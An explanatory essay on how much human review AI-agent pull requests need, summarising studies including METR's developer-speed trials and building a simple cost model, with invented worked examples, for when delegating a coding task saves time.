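If size determined how much review a change needs, a team could plan reviewers' time from the number of changed lines. In *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) tested how far this is possible by training statistical models to predict the number of review comments and, for merged pull requests, the time to merge. The models used what a maintainer can see when a pull request opens, such as its description, the number of lines and files it changes, and the project's popularity.

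The predictions were poor, explaining 20% of the variation in the number of comments and 12% of the variation in time to merge. They were off by an average of one comment and 24 hours. The number of lines and files changed mattered more for these measures than for whether the project accepted the pull request. Agents' pull requests drew slightly more discussion and took somewhat longer to merge than human ones, but the effort to review them was about as predictable.

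Size is therefore a useful but weak clue to how much review a change needs. A change to twenty files may need little discussion if it repeats a familiar pattern, while a ten-line change may raise a difficult design question. Time to merge and number of comments are also only rough measures of review effort. A pull request may wait all weekend for a two-minute reading, and an hour of careful reading may produce no comments.

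Minutes of review would be a better measure, but there seem to be no published figures for agents' changes of different sizes. In its study of patches that pass the tests, METR asked maintainers how long they took to review each patch and how long they would need to write a proper one from scratch, but its report gives neither figure. The original fixes averaged about 17 lines, so the answers would cover mainly small changes.

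Older research on human code suggests that review may become less effective as changes grow. Farrag cites a 2015 study by Bosu and colleagues in which the share of useful comments fell as changes touched more files. He also cites Thongtanunam and colleagues, who found that modules had more defects after release when more of their reviewers lacked expertise in them. A large change is more likely to include code its reviewer doesn't know.

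Reviewers say their effort depends on how a change is presented. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries. Respondents wanted a pull request to have a limited scope, an explanation grounded in the project, evidence beyond a passing CI run, and a person who would answer questions and take responsibility for the code after the merge. Without these, the reviewer has to work out why the change exists and whether it is safe, even if the code is correct. Respondents did not reject pull requests merely because AI had written them.

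These are opinions and answers to hypothetical scenarios, not measurements of time. Rahman and colleagues do cite one large study, by Zhong and colleagues, of 278,790 review conversations. It found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human code. If a typical human change took two rounds, that would be about one extra round for every four or five AI-generated changes.

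Hora and Robbes found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred projects on GitHub, according to Rahman and colleagues. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required a human to be involved and 51% required contributors to disclose AI use.

### METR's trials of developer speed

Review matters to a team partly because it affects the total time a task takes. METR measured that total in a randomized trial (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. The tasks took two hours on average, and a virtual coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

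The developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20%.

METR also analyzed screen recordings and found that when AI was allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time (about 11 minutes of a two-hour task) reviewing and cleaning up its output, and 4% waiting for it. The 9% figure is the closest these studies come to measuring review time, but it comes from developers working alongside the AI, not maintainers reading a finished pull request.

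The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Becker and colleagues think this low reliability contributed to the slowdown, along with the size of the projects and the developers' excessive optimism. The developers' expertise also played a part, as they had worked on their projects for five years on average, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. Someone new to the code might have benefited from the same tools.

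METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, using newer tools. For ten developers from the original trial, AI cut task completion time by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. For newly recruited developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

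The true improvement was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One participant avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. The trial therefore left out many of the tasks where AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made people less willing to work without AI.

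An independent reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), estimated a 6% speedup over the whole sample and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This suggests that the choice of task matters and that developers may have some ability to pick suitable tasks, even though those in the first trial misjudged the overall effect.

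METR is changing the design of its study because of these problems. Its published trials do not cover 2026 models, which complete far more tasks without help. The time a person spends per task has probably fallen since, but success rates alone are not enough to calculate by how much.

### When delegation saves time

A simple rule combines success rates with human time. Suppose describing a task takes *s* minutes, reviewing the result takes *r* minutes, and doing the work by hand would take *h* minutes. The chance that the agent's result is usable is *p*. If it isn't usable, the person still has to do the work by hand, so the expected human time with an agent is

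s + r + (1 − p) × h

Delegation saves time if this is less than *h*, which simplifies to

s + r < p × h

The agent's running time doesn't count if the person can do something else while it runs. The three cases below are invented and treat two days as 16 working hours.

| Task | s | r | p | s + r | p × h | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-minute fix | 3 min | 6 min | 0.9 | 9 min | 9 min | none |
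| 30-minute fix | 3 min | 8 min | 0.8 | 11 min | 24 min | 13 min |
| Two-day change | 60 min | 240 min | 0.4 | 300 min | 384 min | 84 min |

The agent is most reliable on the 10-minute fix but saves no time there, because describing and checking the fix takes nearly as long as making it. Even a perfect agent would save only one minute. On the 30-minute fix, the agent reduces the time needed by 43%, and it would break even with a success rate of only 37%.

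The average saving on the two-day change is only about 9%, with a 40% chance of saving 11 hours and a 60% chance of losing five. Delegation would lose an average of 12 minutes if the agent's chance of success were 30% instead of 40%, or 36 minutes if the chance stayed at 40% but the review took six hours instead of four. Both the success rate and the review effort are hard to predict for large changes, so a team can't be confident that delegating this one would save time.

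The value of *h* depends on who would otherwise do the work. Suppose description and review take 25 minutes in total, the agent succeeds 80% of the time, and the person does the work themselves when it fails. A maintainer who could fix the bug in 20 minutes loses nine minutes on average by delegating. A new colleague who would need two hours saves 71 minutes, although in practice they would also review more slowly and miss more mistakes. This fits METR's finding that AI slowed developers most on familiar tasks.

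The rule sometimes undervalues an unusable result by treating it as worthless. Engineers at Meta found some partly correct patches useful as a starting point. Sending a patch back for correction can also take less work than starting again, though it adds another round of description and review. But a developer who switches to other work while the agent runs needs time to return to the task, and that time belongs in *r*.

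Many teams have a colleague review every change, including those written by hand. For these teams, using an agent adds only the time that the person who delegated the task spends reading the patch first, plus any extra time the colleague needs to review an agent's change. The study by Zhong and colleagues suggests that agents' changes do take longer to review.

A team should time some of its own tasks before relying on the rule, because METR's first trial shows that developers can feel faster while working more slowly. Recording the description time, review time and outcome for a few dozen similar tasks would give much more accurate figures than asking people afterwards.

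### The cost of a missed fault

So far, the rule assumes that review catches every fault. Let *d* be the extra chance, compared with doing the work by hand, that a fault gets past review, and let *c* be the time needed to deal with the consequences. Delegation then saves time if

s + r + d × c < p × h

The comparison by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues gives a rough estimate of *d* for 2025 agents. About 13 more merges per thousand, or a little over 1%, needed follow-up fixes when an agent had written the change. The next table uses 1% for the two small fixes and an invented 5% for the two-day change, which has more places where a fault could go unnoticed.

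| Task | Saving if a missed fault costs nothing | Costs 2 hours | Costs 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-minute fix | 0 min | −1 min | −60 min |
| 30-minute fix | 13 min | 12 min | −47 min |
| Two-day change | 84 min | 78 min | −216 min |

A fault that takes two hours to repair, such as a misaligned button or an error on a page that only employees use, hardly changes the result. But a fault in code that charges customers, deletes records or controls access to private data could take up 100 hours, and using the agent would then lose time on all three tasks. A single missed fault of this kind would cancel the time saved by more than 400 of the 30-minute fixes, even though the fix is just as small and the agent is as likely to succeed.

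More careful review can sometimes restore the saving. Suppose five extra minutes of review on the 30-minute fix reduced the extra risk from 1% to 0.1%. The expected time lost to a missed fault would fall from 60 minutes to six, and the total would be 3 + 13 + 6, or 22 minutes. The agent is expected to save 24 minutes, so delegating the small fix would again save time, but only two minutes.

It is not known whether five minutes would reduce the risk that much. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that, across all projects, merged agent pull requests that later needed a fix had spent slightly less time under review and received slightly less review activity, such as comments, than those that didn't. Within the same project, however, a pull request with ten times as much review activity had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix. Difficult changes probably get more discussion and contain more faults,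 so neither comparison shows how many faults an extra reading would catch.

For the most critical code, a team can't easily measure how often faults get past review. To be 95% confident that this happens in fewer than one change in a thousand, it would need about 3,000 changes in a row with no missed faults. Limiting the damage a fault can do, for example by capping how many records a job can delete, is often more practical.
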